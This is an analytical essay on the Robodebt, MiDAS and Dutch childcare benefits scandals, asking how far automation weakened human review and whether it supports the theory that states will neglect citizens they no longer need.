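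In Australia, even officials who had the right file could have trouble reading it. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat part-time on the federal benefits tribunal for nearly forty years, describes the problem in *The Automated Welfare State* (2023). Centrelink's debt software produced printouts full of acronyms, laid out to suit the staff who entered the data. Internal reviewers were short of time and often concentrated on very basic errors, such as whether the agency had wrongly recorded someone as part of a couple. A reviewer checking for such errors is unlikely to ask whether a person's annual income shows what she earned in a particular fortnight.

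Other reviewers understand the decision but have little or no power to change it. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument is a statistical tool that sorts unemployed people by their risk of staying out of work, and Carney reports that caseworkers have little scope to override the result. A health professional can reassess a jobseeker who has special barriers to work, but only in exceptional circumstances. Assessors who use the country's aged care tool cannot override it at all. In Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, caseworkers use profiling tools as advice and keep the final say. Governments can evidently adopt such tools and still leave the decision to staff, so Australia chose to limit its caseworkers' discretion.

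Sometimes the law gives officials discretion that the software leaves out. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) describes the system that Australia uses to penalise jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. Parliament had replaced a compulsory penalty with a discretionary one, which an official was to impose only after looking into all the person's circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in August 2025 that nobody had programmed the change, so the system still treated the penalty as compulsory and skipped the inquiry that was supposed to protect people. Few people permanently lost payments, at around 50 decisions a quarter, but these were the cases where the law required human judgement.

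Direct evidence that officials suffered for overriding a system is harder to find, though Ontario comes close. The province introduced welfare software with an audit trail because it thought caseworkers were being too generous. The software replaced them as the real legal decision-makers, but they won back much of their discretion through complicated workarounds. Caseworkers who needed workarounds to use their judgement presumably didn't expect approval for using it. In Michigan, the contractor that recommended automation treated the staff's reluctance to find fraud as a fault in the agency's culture, which probably discouraged that reluctance. But Ontario also shows that officials can resist, and that a formal description of a system may understate how much they still control.

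### Michigan's findings with and without an investigator

The best measurements of what human review achieved come from Michigan, where the agency rechecked its own fraud findings and sorted them by how much of the work a computer had done.

MiDAS's final error rate for cases that the computer decided was 85 per cent. The often-quoted figure of 93 per cent, which appeared in December 2016 in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from a review of only some of those cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers another 22,589 unappealed cases, in which the computer had raised the suspicion of fraud and then referred the case to an investigator. The agency reversed 44 per cent of those findings.

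So when an investigator was involved before the finding was made, the share of findings later overturned was about half as large. I think this is some evidence that people made a difference, but the comparison has weaknesses. Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. The computer tended to close a case when a claimant failed to answer, and under the legal settlement examiners overturned every finding based only on a failure to answer, so that rule accounts for some of the 85 per cent. The agency also changed how it classified cases. In May 2017 it counted about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, over 5,000 more than it attributed to investigators in August.

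The 44 per cent figure may also make investigators look less effective than they were, because the review covered only people whom the agency had found guilty. If an investigator cleared a flagged claimant, her case wasn't counted. Investigators could have stopped a great many false accusations that the figure leaves out.

Still, 44 per cent is a terrible result for cases in which a trained person was supposed to have looked. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) helps to explain it. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of the reversals, it had originally spread a claimant's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all the reviewed findings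 that fell because of averaging:

0.475 × 0.72 = 0.342, or about 34 per cent

The other reasons together account for only about 13 per cent, so without the averaging problem, findings with human involvement would have held up fairly well. Staff could apparently catch many things, but they often accepted a weekly wage that the software had made up by dividing by 13. Some of these claimants may really have worked while on benefit. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed such findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. The federal judge in Davison's case had no objection to using averaging to start an investigation, but he objected to a fraud finding based on nothing else.

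The remaining reversals show what more careful review could have done the first time. In 15 per cent of them, or about 1,000 cases, the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 per cent, it considered information that it had received after its original decision. In 5 per cent, or roughly 340 cases, the agency had accused someone of fraud when there had been no overpayment at all, and a member of staff had been involved in each of these findings.

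"Involvement" overstates the staff's role in these cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the computer identifying potential fraud first, with staff involvement and contact with the claimant coming later. Staff could then follow the computer's own logic trees, fixed rules under which a missing reply led to a finding of fraud.

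### Why a low override rate proves so little

Michigan's review measured how many bad findings got past the reviewers. Most discussions of human oversight instead use the override rate, the share of a system's decisions that officials replace with their own. The override rate is easier to collect because the software can log it, but it is also easy to misread.

Suppose that a share *e* of a system's decisions are wrong, that officials catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, and that they mistakenly overturn a share *f* of the right ones. Then:

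override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Two systems can have the same override rate but leave very different numbers of people with wrong decisions. Suppose each system makes 1,000 decisions and, for simplicity, officials never overturn a right one. If the first system is wrong 1 per cent of the time and its officials catch every error, they override 10 decisions, or 1 per cent, and no errors remain. If the second is wrong half the time and its officials catch only 2 per cent of the errors, they also override 10 decisions, but 490 people are left with a wrong one.

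A very low override rate could therefore mean that officials have stopped thinking or that they have nothing to correct. A high rate is ambiguous too, because officials may be overturning good decisions out of prejudice or habit. To tell these apart, someone has to redo a sample of the decisions that officials left alone, working from the evidence and preferably without seeing the system's answer. Michigan did a similar review only after a lawsuit, and the results still can't be used to calculate an override rate because the published figures leave out the people whom investigators cleared.

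The sample also has to be large enough to examine particular groups. Carney cites a study of a Flemish tool for predicting long-term unemployment, in which jobseekers born abroad were 2.6 times more likely to be wrongly classed as high risk. Officials could override a fair number of the tool's results and still leave that disparity unchanged.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, makes the related complaint that many measures of AI use can't distinguish use that empowers people from use that disempowers them. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may be happy with the arrangement and in full control of what they build. The post suggests combining these measures with other evidence, such as interviews with users. In a benefits office, interviewers could ask caseworkers when they last disagreed with the software and what happened next. Interviews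 can uncover workarounds like Ontario's, which an override log can miss.

### Reviewers outside the agency

Judges and tribunals have three advantages over an agency's own clerks: they don't work for the agency, they hear from the person concerned, and the agency can't tell them to follow its logic tree. Michigan's unemployment agency usually failed to defend its decisions when claimants reached a judge. *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (FOX 17, 2016) reports the state auditor's finding that administrative law judges upheld the agency in 8 per cent of misrepresentation cases and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the decision in the other 92 per cent.

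People who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't, and a judge who sends a case back hasn't decided it. Judges also upheld the agency only 21 per cent of the time in ordinary benefit disputes, so its trouble wasn't confined to fraud cases. Even so, a hearing before a judge could clearly change the result.

Very few cases reached an appeal. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period resolved on appeal and 62,784 in which nobody appealed. On those numbers, the most effective reviewers in the system dealt with about 7 per cent of the fraud findings. Appeals were also slow, with a backlog that passed 26,000 in April 2015. Deb Fragel, an advocate for unemployed workers, complained that people took time off work and travelled to hearings only for the case to be dismissed when they got there.

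An appeal could also end up back with the agency, as Grant Bauserman's did. The agency withdrew its accusations against him on 30 September 2015, three weeks after he filed a class action, according to the Supreme Court of Michigan. The timing suggests the lawsuit got the agency to read his evidence when his protest hadn't, though the agency had switched off automatic fraud findings that August and may have been reconsidering such cases anyway. His fellow plaintiff Teddy Broe said he had missed the deadline because the notices went to an online account he no longer used. He wrote to the agency in April 2015 to explain this. It took his tax refunds in May, and it rejected his appeal as late before deciding in his favour that November.

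Australia's tribunal reached even fewer people. *The Automated Welfare State* estimates that it corrected only 0.05 per cent of Robodebt errors. Carney's later lecture counts 794,000 unfounded debts, and if the percentage applies to that total, the tribunal corrected about 400 of them. Its members had the skill to understand the printouts, but debtors needed confidence and resources to reach the tribunal.

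The tribunal's rulings should have mattered far beyond those 400 people, because some of them addressed whether the whole method was legal. Carney was instrumental in ruling Robodebt unlawful. He faults the department for averaging, reversing the burden of proof and applying the wrong standard of proof. None of these errors was specific to one debtor, since averaging alone, for example, could not prove anyone's debt.

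A tribunal ruling settles only one person's debt. An agency can accept the loss, cancel that debt, and keep treating everyone else as before. Unless it appeals, no higher court gets the chance to set a rule that binds it. The agency can also end a test case by giving the claimant what she wants before a judge decides whether the debt was lawful. Carney accuses the government of "gaming" both the tribunal's decisions and the early test cases in the Federal Court. In March 2018 he published an article questioning whether the debts had any legal proof behind them. The department kept raising debts from averages alone for another twenty months.

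Review failed here even though the reviewers did nothing wrong. Tribunal members had the information, time and authority to decide the case in front of them, but they could not make the department apply the answer to the next case. Automation made this gap in their authority much more damaging, because an agency that ignores the principle behind a ruling can harm far more people when software does the work than when staff investigate each case. But software did not create the gap, and a department with enough clerks could have exploited it too.

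Dutch parents did reach judges, but until October 2019 the judges upheld the demands for full repayment. The courts were independent, considered one family at a time, and were not guided by a risk score. They could see that the state was demanding an enormous sum because of a missing receipt. They read the statute as leaving no room for proportionality, although their later change of course suggests that it had left some.

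I find this case the most awkward for anyone who thinks automation took away human judgement. Human judgement was available at a senior level, and it produced the same result as a rigid program would have, because a person who believes the rules forbid mercy is just as inflexible. Unlike a program, though, the judges could reconsider, and after some years they did.

### When a signature counts in law

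Applying Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires distinguishing real human involvement from nominal involvement. The article gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

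Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human participation took a decision outside the article, an agency could avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the system produced. European regulators have therefore said that a token gesture isn't enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. By that test, review by a Michigan examiner who applies a logic tree to an unreturned form looks very much like a token gesture, though Michigan isn't bound by EU law.

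In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a second loophole in the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how it had scored her. SCHUFA could say that it had only produced a number, and the lender could say that its own staff had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it in deciding whether to lend.

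The ruling fits the dispute over the Dutch risk model surprisingly well. If Niu is right that case officers couldn't in practice overcome a high-risk label, they were drawing strongly on the score, and a court could treat the scoring as the decision. If the score only determined which files officials opened, and they then decided from the documents, that argument is much weaker. To settle the question, a court would need to know how officials treated high-scoring files compared with files that reached them another way. An override rate wouldn't be enough, for the reasons above.

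Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that legal requirements of this kind call for. He thinks these requirements may do harm by legitimising flawed systems, since an agency can point to the official who is supposed to catch errors, and blame her when she doesn't. He would require agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it is suitable and that there is evidence the proposed oversight will work.

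Michigan supports much of Green's argument. Agency employees gave sworn evidence that they had been involved in the decisions against Davison and Pak, and their involvement protected neither claimant. However, findings that had gone to an investigator were about half as likely to be reversed as those that had not, and even if the real effect was much smaller, it would be reckless to remove the investigators because they were imperfect. Green's proposal doesn't require this. An agency could keep its reviewers and still have to prove that they catch errors, for example by planting known mistakes among the files and counting how many they miss. The proposal would help less against a government that is content with the errors, because such a government could also write a reassuring evaluation.

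### How much judgement had machines replaced?

RAND's researchers want to detect this kind of loss as it happens. In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux proposes tracking the scope of an AI's authority (whether it handles one task or many), override rates, and how long people have to decide. He cares more about the trend in each than its level, because each step in handing decisions to a machine may look sensible on its own. Trends also make override rates less ambiguous. If overrides fall while the error rate in re-examined cases stays the same, officials are probably deferring more.

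*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of participants who can together settle a choice. It is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any member. The paper proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human. In the worst case, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

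When MiDAS opened a case, sent the questionnaire, got no reply and issued a finding of fraud, the minimal coalition contained only the software. If a case needed an examiner's approval, the coalition also included the examiner, at least on paper. But if she was instructed to approve every finding based on a missing reply, her approval could not change the outcome, and whoever wrote the instructions belonged in the coalition instead of her. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions. An agency could meet such a minimum with nominal reviewers unless there is a way to check whether each reviewer could have said no.

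They also describe agenda control, in which AI shapes which options people get to consider but leaves the decision to them. This is closer to what happened to the Michigan staff who accepted averaged wages. They were still free to decide, but they based their decision on a false premise from the software.

MiDAS had the widest scope by Boudreaux's measure. It could handle a case from the first suspicion to collecting the money, and staff could take over any part except producing the questionnaire. Its computer-resolved findings clearly pass the substitution test, because a machine judged a person's honesty, which the law treats as a question of intent. The cases that went to investigators pass only in part, because officials sometimes changed the results. But in about a third of the investigators' cases reviewed by May 2017, officials had let through a finding that depended on an average.

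Robodebt's software decided the outcome for people who never responded, because it calculated their debts without any officer looking for evidence of what they had earned. When people managed to get a reassessment, officers could and did reduce their debts, sometimes to zero, although the first officer to reassess Ms H's debt got it wrong. In the Dutch affair, software helped to choose which parents to investigate, but officials and judges mostly decided the outcome, unless the risk label constrained the officials as tightly as Niu believes.

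Michigan, at least, also reversed the trend. In August 2015 the agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings and gave the decisions back to trained staff. Boudreaux suggests that people may one day be unable to take such decisions back because nobody will remember how to make them. After less than two years of MiDAS, the agency still employed people who knew how to make them.

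## Did automation make governments less dependent on the people they harmed?

A government has to tolerate some objections from the staff and taxpayers it needs. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect a state to care less about its citizens as machines take over their work. But replacing an examiner with a program doesn't by itself show that the state depends less on the people it judges. Michigan could use MiDAS to assess claimants' honesty, and do it badly, while needing those claimants as much as before.

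A scheme has to meet two conditions to pass the test of weakened incentive. Automation must have made the government need some people less, and the government must previously have treated claimants better because it needed those people. Most of the theory is about the second condition.

### Why rulers make concessions

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) compares the founders of European states to racketeers. A lord who wanted to defeat his rivals needed men, food and money, and he took them from the people under his control. When ordinary people resisted hard enough, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which constrained later rulers. Tilly contrasts this with twentieth-century states that got their weapons and military training from a foreign patron. Their armies never had to bargain with the population, and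 they could easily overshadow every other organisation in the country.

In this account, people gained nothing just by being useful. They also had to resist, and they achieved much more when part of the ruling class joined them, as the English gentry did against Charles I.

Tilly admits that his essay contains "no evidence worthy of the name", and other scholars doubt the bargaining story. Boucoyannis argues that representative institutions failed where rulers were weak at the start and their subjects could bargain hard. *No taxation without administration* shows how European states could have built up their tax systems solely by getting better at assessing their subjects' wealth. If these critics are right, rulers' need for their subjects explains less about where rights came from than Tilly thought.

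A modern government seldom bargains this openly, but it still saves money when people obey willingly. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, point out that a government that rules by force alone must spend enormous sums on watching and punishing people. Taxes depend on what they call quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to pay while knowing that the state may punish those who don't. Using interviews with 23,151 people in 18 African countries, they found that people who thought their government fair and trustworthy were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department.

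The survey measured people's stated willingness to obey, not whether they paid their taxes. It also tested only one of the two claims the disempowerment argument needs. Fair treatment may well make people more cooperative, but the argument also requires that governments treat people fairly in order to get their cooperation, and stop once they no longer need it.

### States that live on oil

Oil states are the usual evidence for that second half. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, defines a rentier state as one whose economy depends heavily on income from abroad that few of its people work to produce, and whose government receives most of that income. In the Arab oil states of the time, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of government revenue, and no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force worked in producing and distributing it. Beblawi thought citizens who paid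 virtually no tax demanded much less say in politics.

These governments did not neglect their citizens. Kuwait's ruler decided to share part of the oil money, and the state bought land from notable families at prices hardly related to the market. Governments provided health care and schooling free or very cheaply. But people received much of this as a favour from the ruler, who could give more to those he liked. That resembles relative disempowerment, in which people live well but don't steer. (Whether the description still fits is a matter of dispute. The Belfer Center (2026) cites the Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, who calls the Gulf economies "post-oil and post-rentier".)

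Oil seems to help dictatorships last. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews hundreds of studies and reports that, among the countries that had successfully moved to democracy since 1960, none earned more from oil and gas than Mexico. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute that oil is the cause. They followed individual countries over time and found no link between reliance on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. Ross replies that repressive and violent countries attract less investment in oil exploration, which should hide oil's effect rather than exaggerate it.

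But the welfare scandals happened in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, which all had long-established elections and courts, so the more relevant question is how oil affects countries that are already democratic. Ross calls the evidence on this "more ambiguous". Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few suggest that the effect depends on the country's wealth and the strength of its institutions. The record of the oil states gives some reason to think that a government that doesn't need its people can put off democracy for a long time, but much less reason to think that an existing democracy will collapse when the need goes away.

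### What the state wanted from claimants

None of the three schemes used machines to replace claimants' work or the taxes they paid. When Centrelink's software began raising debts, the Australian treasury relied on income tax as much as it had the year before. The scandals therefore don't show that automation made governments less dependent on people's work or taxes.

However, many of the victims were economically useful to the state, which ruined some of them anyway. The Dutch benefit mainly helped working or studying parents pay for childcare, so many of the affected families were supplying the labour that the government wanted from them. Many Australians who received Robodebt letters were casual workers, and some had been off benefits and presumably paying tax for years.

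This fits poorly with the simplest version of the dependence theory. A state depends on its workers collectively but can lose any one of them with little effect, so a single family has almost no leverage, even in a country that would collapse if everyone stopped working. People need some way to act together, and a mother who believes she is the only one who had trouble with a form has no reason to look for others to join.

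A government that needs people's labour can also treat them more harshly. Piven and Cloward (1993), in *Poor Relief and the Dramaturgy of Work*, argue that governments expand welfare during economic crises to head off unrest, then return to getting people to accept badly paid jobs once the danger passes. On this view, relief is stingy and humiliating partly because employers want the labour of the poor. If machines made that labour worthless, the state would lose one reason to pay the poor and one reason to make their lives miserable. We can't tell from the theory which loss would matter more.

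### Making trouble at the welfare office

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward thought that the poor could win concessions by causing trouble, even if they had no jobs to strike from. In *The Weight of the Poor* (1966), they proposed signing up so many poor Americans for welfare that it would create a political crisis and, they hoped, force new laws against poverty. Piven helped found the National Welfare Rights Organization that year, and it grew to more than 20,000 paying members. Looking back, she told Gross (2020), in *The Weight of Movements*, that people without steady jobs were "equally capable of clogging the system".

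Davey's *The fate of the placid poor* reports that later studies repeatedly found that unrest helped the poor. Critics disagreed about how often it worked. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* argues that protest was apparently much less extensive during one period when it should have been producing gains. It also argues that disruption can backfire. The US Congress responded to the strike wave of 1946–47 by passing the Taft-Hartley Act, a serious defeat for unions.

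If Piven is right that everyone has some power to withdraw their cooperation, Robodebt took much of that power away from welfare recipients, apparently without anyone intending it. Under the old procedure, when a recipient ignored a letter, an officer had to find out her earnings some other way. If thousands of people had ignored their letters at once, the officers would have fallen far behind. Under the automated procedure, the software averaged the income of anyone who didn't reply, so a mass refusal to answer would have made the department's work easier.

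Claimants could still overwhelm the stages that relied on people, such as the phone lines and appeals. Michigan developed a long appeals backlog without any campaign to create one. But a backlog puts pressure on an agency only if the agency has to wait too. Grant Bauserman lost his tax refund while the agency already had his protest, so the delay cost him money but had little effect on the agency. A rule suspending collection until someone had heard the appeal would have shifted the burden of delay to the agency, whether or not it used computers.

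Levi and colleagues think unfair treatment is expensive for governments because it makes people less willing to obey, and governments must then detect and punish evasion. That expense falls if software can compare everybody's tax and benefit records and send the bills. Before Robodebt, an officer had to spend time on each discrepancy that the department followed up. Automation therefore reduced the department's need for claimants' cooperation, though it didn't change their value as workers and taxpayers. Claimants had rarely if ever deliberately withheld cooperation as leverage, so it's hard to say how much they lost in practice.

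### Losing the need for caseworkers

The department's need for its own staff fell much further. It had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. From July 2015 its staff worked through about 100,000 by hand in roughly a year, having left recipients to find the evidence themselves. For the first full financial year of automation the department expected 783,000. The two increases were:

100,000 ÷ 20,000 = 5

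783,000 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 8

Moving the work onto recipients multiplied the number of cases about fivefold, and software was supposed to multiply it about eightfold more. These figures are rough, because the eightfold increase is a forecast and the department may have moved more staff onto the job in 2015. But they suggest that the department could have greatly reduced its reliance on caseworkers without any new software, by making recipients do the caseworkers' job.

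The shortage of officers had protected people in a way that no one planned. An agency that wants to recover money has reason to pursue a case only if

*p* × *D* > *c*

where *D* is the debt, *p* is the chance of collecting it, and *c* is the cost of investigating. Take a suspected debt of A$600 with an even chance of recovery, so that the agency can expect A$300. If an officer's time costs A$400, the file stays in the drawer. If software handles it for A$5, the letter goes out. The inequality doesn't mention whether the person really owes the money, because an agency that collects a wrong debt still gets paid unless somebody makes it give the money back.

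Before Robodebt, the department left around 280,000 discrepancies a year uninvestigated because it lacked the staff to pursue them, not because it thought it had to keep the people involved happy. Many of the discrepancies must have been real overpayments, so this protection wasn't the same as justice. Dependence on scarce labour did make the state gentler, but mostly by slowing it down, which makes Robodebt a rather odd fit for the second condition of the test.

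Caseworkers also protect people through their judgement. Lipsky, the American political scientist who popularised the term "street-level bureaucracy", studied officials who deal with the public in person, such as teachers, police officers and social workers. He argued that their decisions, routines and ways of coping with the workload "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If he is right, a government that wants a harsh policy needs caseworkers to apply it harshly, and they can soften it out of kindness or because they are busy or forgetful.

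Lipsky noted that service bureaucracies consistently favour some clients over others in spite of their own rules. Automation might remove this favouritism, but it can also make it worse. The Dutch tax authority's risk model took nationality into account in every application it scored, whereas a clerk who is suspicious of foreigners affects only the people who come to her desk.

Writing in the Netherlands years before the childcare benefits affair became public, Bovens and Zouridis observed in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) that some large agencies no longer had street-level officials. System analysts and software designers had become the key people. Bovens and Zouridis thought computers had "virtually" perfected the implementation of the law, but worried about the designers' discretion and about fairness in difficult cases.

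Robodebt implemented something the law did not permit, so automation does not guarantee that governments apply the law correctly. But it does move discretion to the designers. Somebody had to decide that MiDAS would treat "I needed the money" as an admission of fraud. An examiner with the same prejudice would have misjudged only the claimants assigned to her, and a colleague might have read the answer differently. The designer's choice applied to every claimant, and the designer never had to meet them.

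An automated agency still depends on people, but on fewer of them, and they work further from the public. Beblawi's oil states were similar, in that a tiny part of the labour force produced most of the wealth. Programmers and contractors can also refuse to do things, but they are less likely to have a reason to if they see the harm only as a number on a dashboard.

### Did the staff's objections protect anyone?

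This matters for claimants only if caseworkers were on their side. The best evidence that some were comes from Michigan, where the contractor recommended automation to overcome the staff's reluctance to find fraud. That reluctance must have had some effect, since the contractor would otherwise have had no reason to recommend a remedy, but the number of people it saved from false accusations is unknown.

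In Australia, the department's old procedure protected people more clearly than any protest by its staff did. The manual allowed averaging only as a last resort, so any officer who followed it protected claimants, whether or not she sympathized with them. Managers rewrote the manual before the software took over, while the department still depended on human staff, which suggests that this dependence gave caseworkers fairly little power over policy. Caseworkers could withhold their labor, but one who resigned in disgust would leave her claimants to a colleague who might care less.

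The Dutch tax authority depended on its officials' labour throughout. Officials asked for the receipts, demanded the repayments and refused the payment plans. This dependence did very little for the families. Some officials may have objected, but most of the demands still went out. A state's need for caseworkers helps claimants about as much as the caseworkers want to help them, and officials who think they are catching fraudsters may not want to help at all.

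Robodebt and MiDAS pass part of the weakened-incentive test. Both agencies came to need fewer caseworkers, and there is evidence in both cases that caseworkers, or the shortage of them, had protected some people from harm. The Dutch affair fails the test because the software mainly selected files for officials who kept their jobs and powers. In all three cases, the state's need for its citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers did not change, and this is the dependence Kulveit and colleagues mainly have in mind.

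### Are claimants a preview of everyone?

The scandals can also be used as more indirect evidence for gradual disempowerment. People on benefits contribute relatively little tax and work while they claim. If human labour loses its value, everyone will be in that position, so how a state treats claimants now might indicate how it will treat everyone then. On this reading, it doesn't matter that automation left the state's need for claimants unchanged, because that need was already low and the scandals show how the state treated them as a result.

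Claimants' political weakness gives this some support. Piven and Cloward wrote that "a placid poor hardly constitute a political constituency", and Davey notes that American cities saw nothing like the 1960s riots for two decades after they published *Regulating the Poor*. Piven told Gross that American leaders had silenced poor people by systematically humiliating them, and that protesters are likely to give up when politicians ignore or insult them. Levi and colleagues similarly expect people who go unheard to feel less ownership of the political system.

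Harsh administration could therefore reinforce itself. People whom an agency treats as cheats may conclude that the government has no interest in what they think and withdraw from politics, which gives politicians even less reason to restrain the agency. This is plausible, but Piven draws on her experience as an organiser, and Levi and colleagues measured willingness to obey, not to vote. A direct test would compare how often people voted or contacted a politician before and after receiving a false debt, with similar people who never received one as a control.

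Voting is compulsory in Australia, so unemployed people there can't have been easy targets simply because they didn't vote. More likely, their votes counted for little because they didn't vote as claimants. Most people don't stay unemployed for long, and someone who was on benefits for five months in 2011 probably didn't think of herself as a welfare recipient when the debt letter came in 2016. She had no organisation to join and, until other people began to talk about their debts, no idea how many others there were.

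Some of the parents in the Netherlands had no say in choosing the government responsible for the investigations, because only Dutch citizens can vote for the national parliament. The risk model also took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, which made parents without Dutch nationality more likely to be investigated. Their lack of a vote was unrelated to any loss of economic value, since they could have a job and pay taxes and still be unable to vote.

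Another problem with the preview is that today's claimants are a minority, and politicians can win votes by promising to protect taxpayers from them. If nobody's labour were worth anything, claimants would be the whole electorate, and there would be no hard-working majority for politicians to set against them. But these voters could no longer strike, and they would have no working allies. Today's claimants are a poor guide to such a world because it would remove some causes of their weakness and some sources of their strength.

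### Why pensioners do better

Pensioners are an obvious counterexample to the idea that states look after only the people whose labour they need. Most pensioners no longer work, many cost the state more than they pay in tax, and no government expects them to fight, yet politicians are usually afraid to cut their pensions.

Pensioners' votes may have protected them because pensioners are a large group with a lasting common interest. Having a vote can't be the whole explanation, since voting is compulsory in Australia and the unemployed vote too. The difference is that pensioners outnumber the unemployed, and a pensioner who votes to protect her pension this year will have the same reason to do so at the next election, while an unemployed voter hopes to have found a job by then. If this explanation is right, it's good news for a world without work, where nearly everyone would permanently share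 such an interest.

One less comfortable explanation is that the state looks after pensioners partly because it needs workers. If it stopped paying pensions, millions of employees would have to support their parents, and those employees can strike, withhold cooperation and vote. Most workers also expect to grow old, and a government that broke its promise to today's pensioners would show them that the taxes and contributions they pay now may buy them nothing. If this is right, the protection could disappear once the state no longer needs workers.

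People generally believe that pensioners have earned their money through past contributions, but suspect that the unemployed haven't. People who worked before automation might still be seen as having earned support. It would be harder to see people born afterwards that way, because they never had the chance to earn anything.

Comparing people who have some of these advantages but lack others would help separate the explanations. Adults who have been too disabled to work since birth have votes and usually relatives, but no record of contributions. Retired people without children have votes and contributions, but no working family to take up their cause. If governments treated childless pensioners as well as other pensioners, that would count against the idea that relatives provide most of the protection, although pension rules that apply to everyone would make the comparison less clear. Children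 are an awkward case for a theory based on votes, since states spend heavily on them even though they can't vote, but their parents can vote and the children will eventually work.

Pensions are evidence that a state can keep supporting people long after it stops needing their labour, but not that it would do so if it needed nobody's labour.

### Did industry give ordinary people their leverage?

Some people who worry about AI and democracy think it is historically unusual for ordinary people to have much leverage over governments. On their account, industrialisation brought large numbers of workers together in cities, where they could organise and strike. States also came to rely on taxes from most of the population and on mass armies for their wars. Ordinary people could therefore cause serious trouble for governments that ignored them. Parties, courts and civil society depend on this leverage,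 so they may be weaker than they look if AI can produce the wealth, watch the population and do the fighting. Strikes, for example, would put little pressure on a government if they barely reduced national output.

The people who make this argument accept that no single theory explains where democracy came from. Their argument also has to account for cases that predate industry. The assemblies and courts of appeal in Tilly's account grew out of struggles that began centuries before factories existed. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* applies to societies without industry the prediction that rulers who depend heavily on taxpayers will provide more public goods and accept more limits on their power. *A predatory democracy?* describes implicit bargaining between politicians and the poor majority in classical Athens. The poor there had real power over taxation, though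 "the poor majority" meant a majority of male citizens, excluding women and slaves.

These cases suggest that people can have leverage over their rulers without industry, but they hardly show that people can have it when their rulers don't depend on them. Rulers needed taxpayers before industrialisation too, and Athens needed its poorer citizens to row its warships. A defender of the argument can say that industrialisation gave nearly everyone a kind of leverage that smaller groups had always had, and that AI could take it away from all of them.

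In many rich democracies, factory employment and union membership have fallen for decades, and robots now do much of the work that once gave strikes their force, yet citizens have kept the vote. Voting rights may no longer depend on the leverage that helped win them, or that leverage may have moved to other workers. Asked how deindustrialisation had changed welfare politics, Piven said that each group has to work out which institutions it can disrupt. She put her hopes in teachers, nurses and retail workers, whom people can see they need. So far, governments that depend less on factory workers have still depended on workers of other kinds, and no democracy has yet had to manage without both.

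## Were the harms caused by political choices rather than by automation?

People, not software, decided that an annual income average could prove a debt in Australia, that Michigan's penalty for fraud would be four times the overpayment, and that the Netherlands would refuse payment plans to parents who couldn't pay. If these policies would have done the same damage when carried out by clerks, the schemes fail the causation test, which requires that people lost recourse because machines replaced staff. But a harsh policy does little harm if an agency lacks the staff to carry it out, so these policies may not have hurt people on this scale without software.

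### How averaging got past Cabinet

The royal commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times reprinted, begins its account of Robodebt with the September 2013 election. The Liberal-National Coalition won with budget control and debt reduction second on its list of priorities. In July 2014 the social services minister, Kevin Andrews, proposed a committee on recovering more of the money the public owed the government. Its terms of reference already included data matching, online self-service and private debt collectors. Andrews's successor, Scott Morrison, told an interviewer in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

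Employees of the Department of Human Services came up with Robodebt in this climate. In late 2014 they raised the idea with the Department of Social Services, whose in-house lawyers warned that the law required the government to look at what a person had actually earned each fortnight. A minute to ministers then said that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February 2015, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

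Eleven days later, officials had a draft proposal for Cabinet that said no legislation was required. It dealt with the legal problem by not mentioning averaging and by falsely stating that the government would keep assessing income as before. The plan still involved 866,857 reviews, and the expected gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, concluded from this that nobody closely involved could have believed the officials had dropped averaging.

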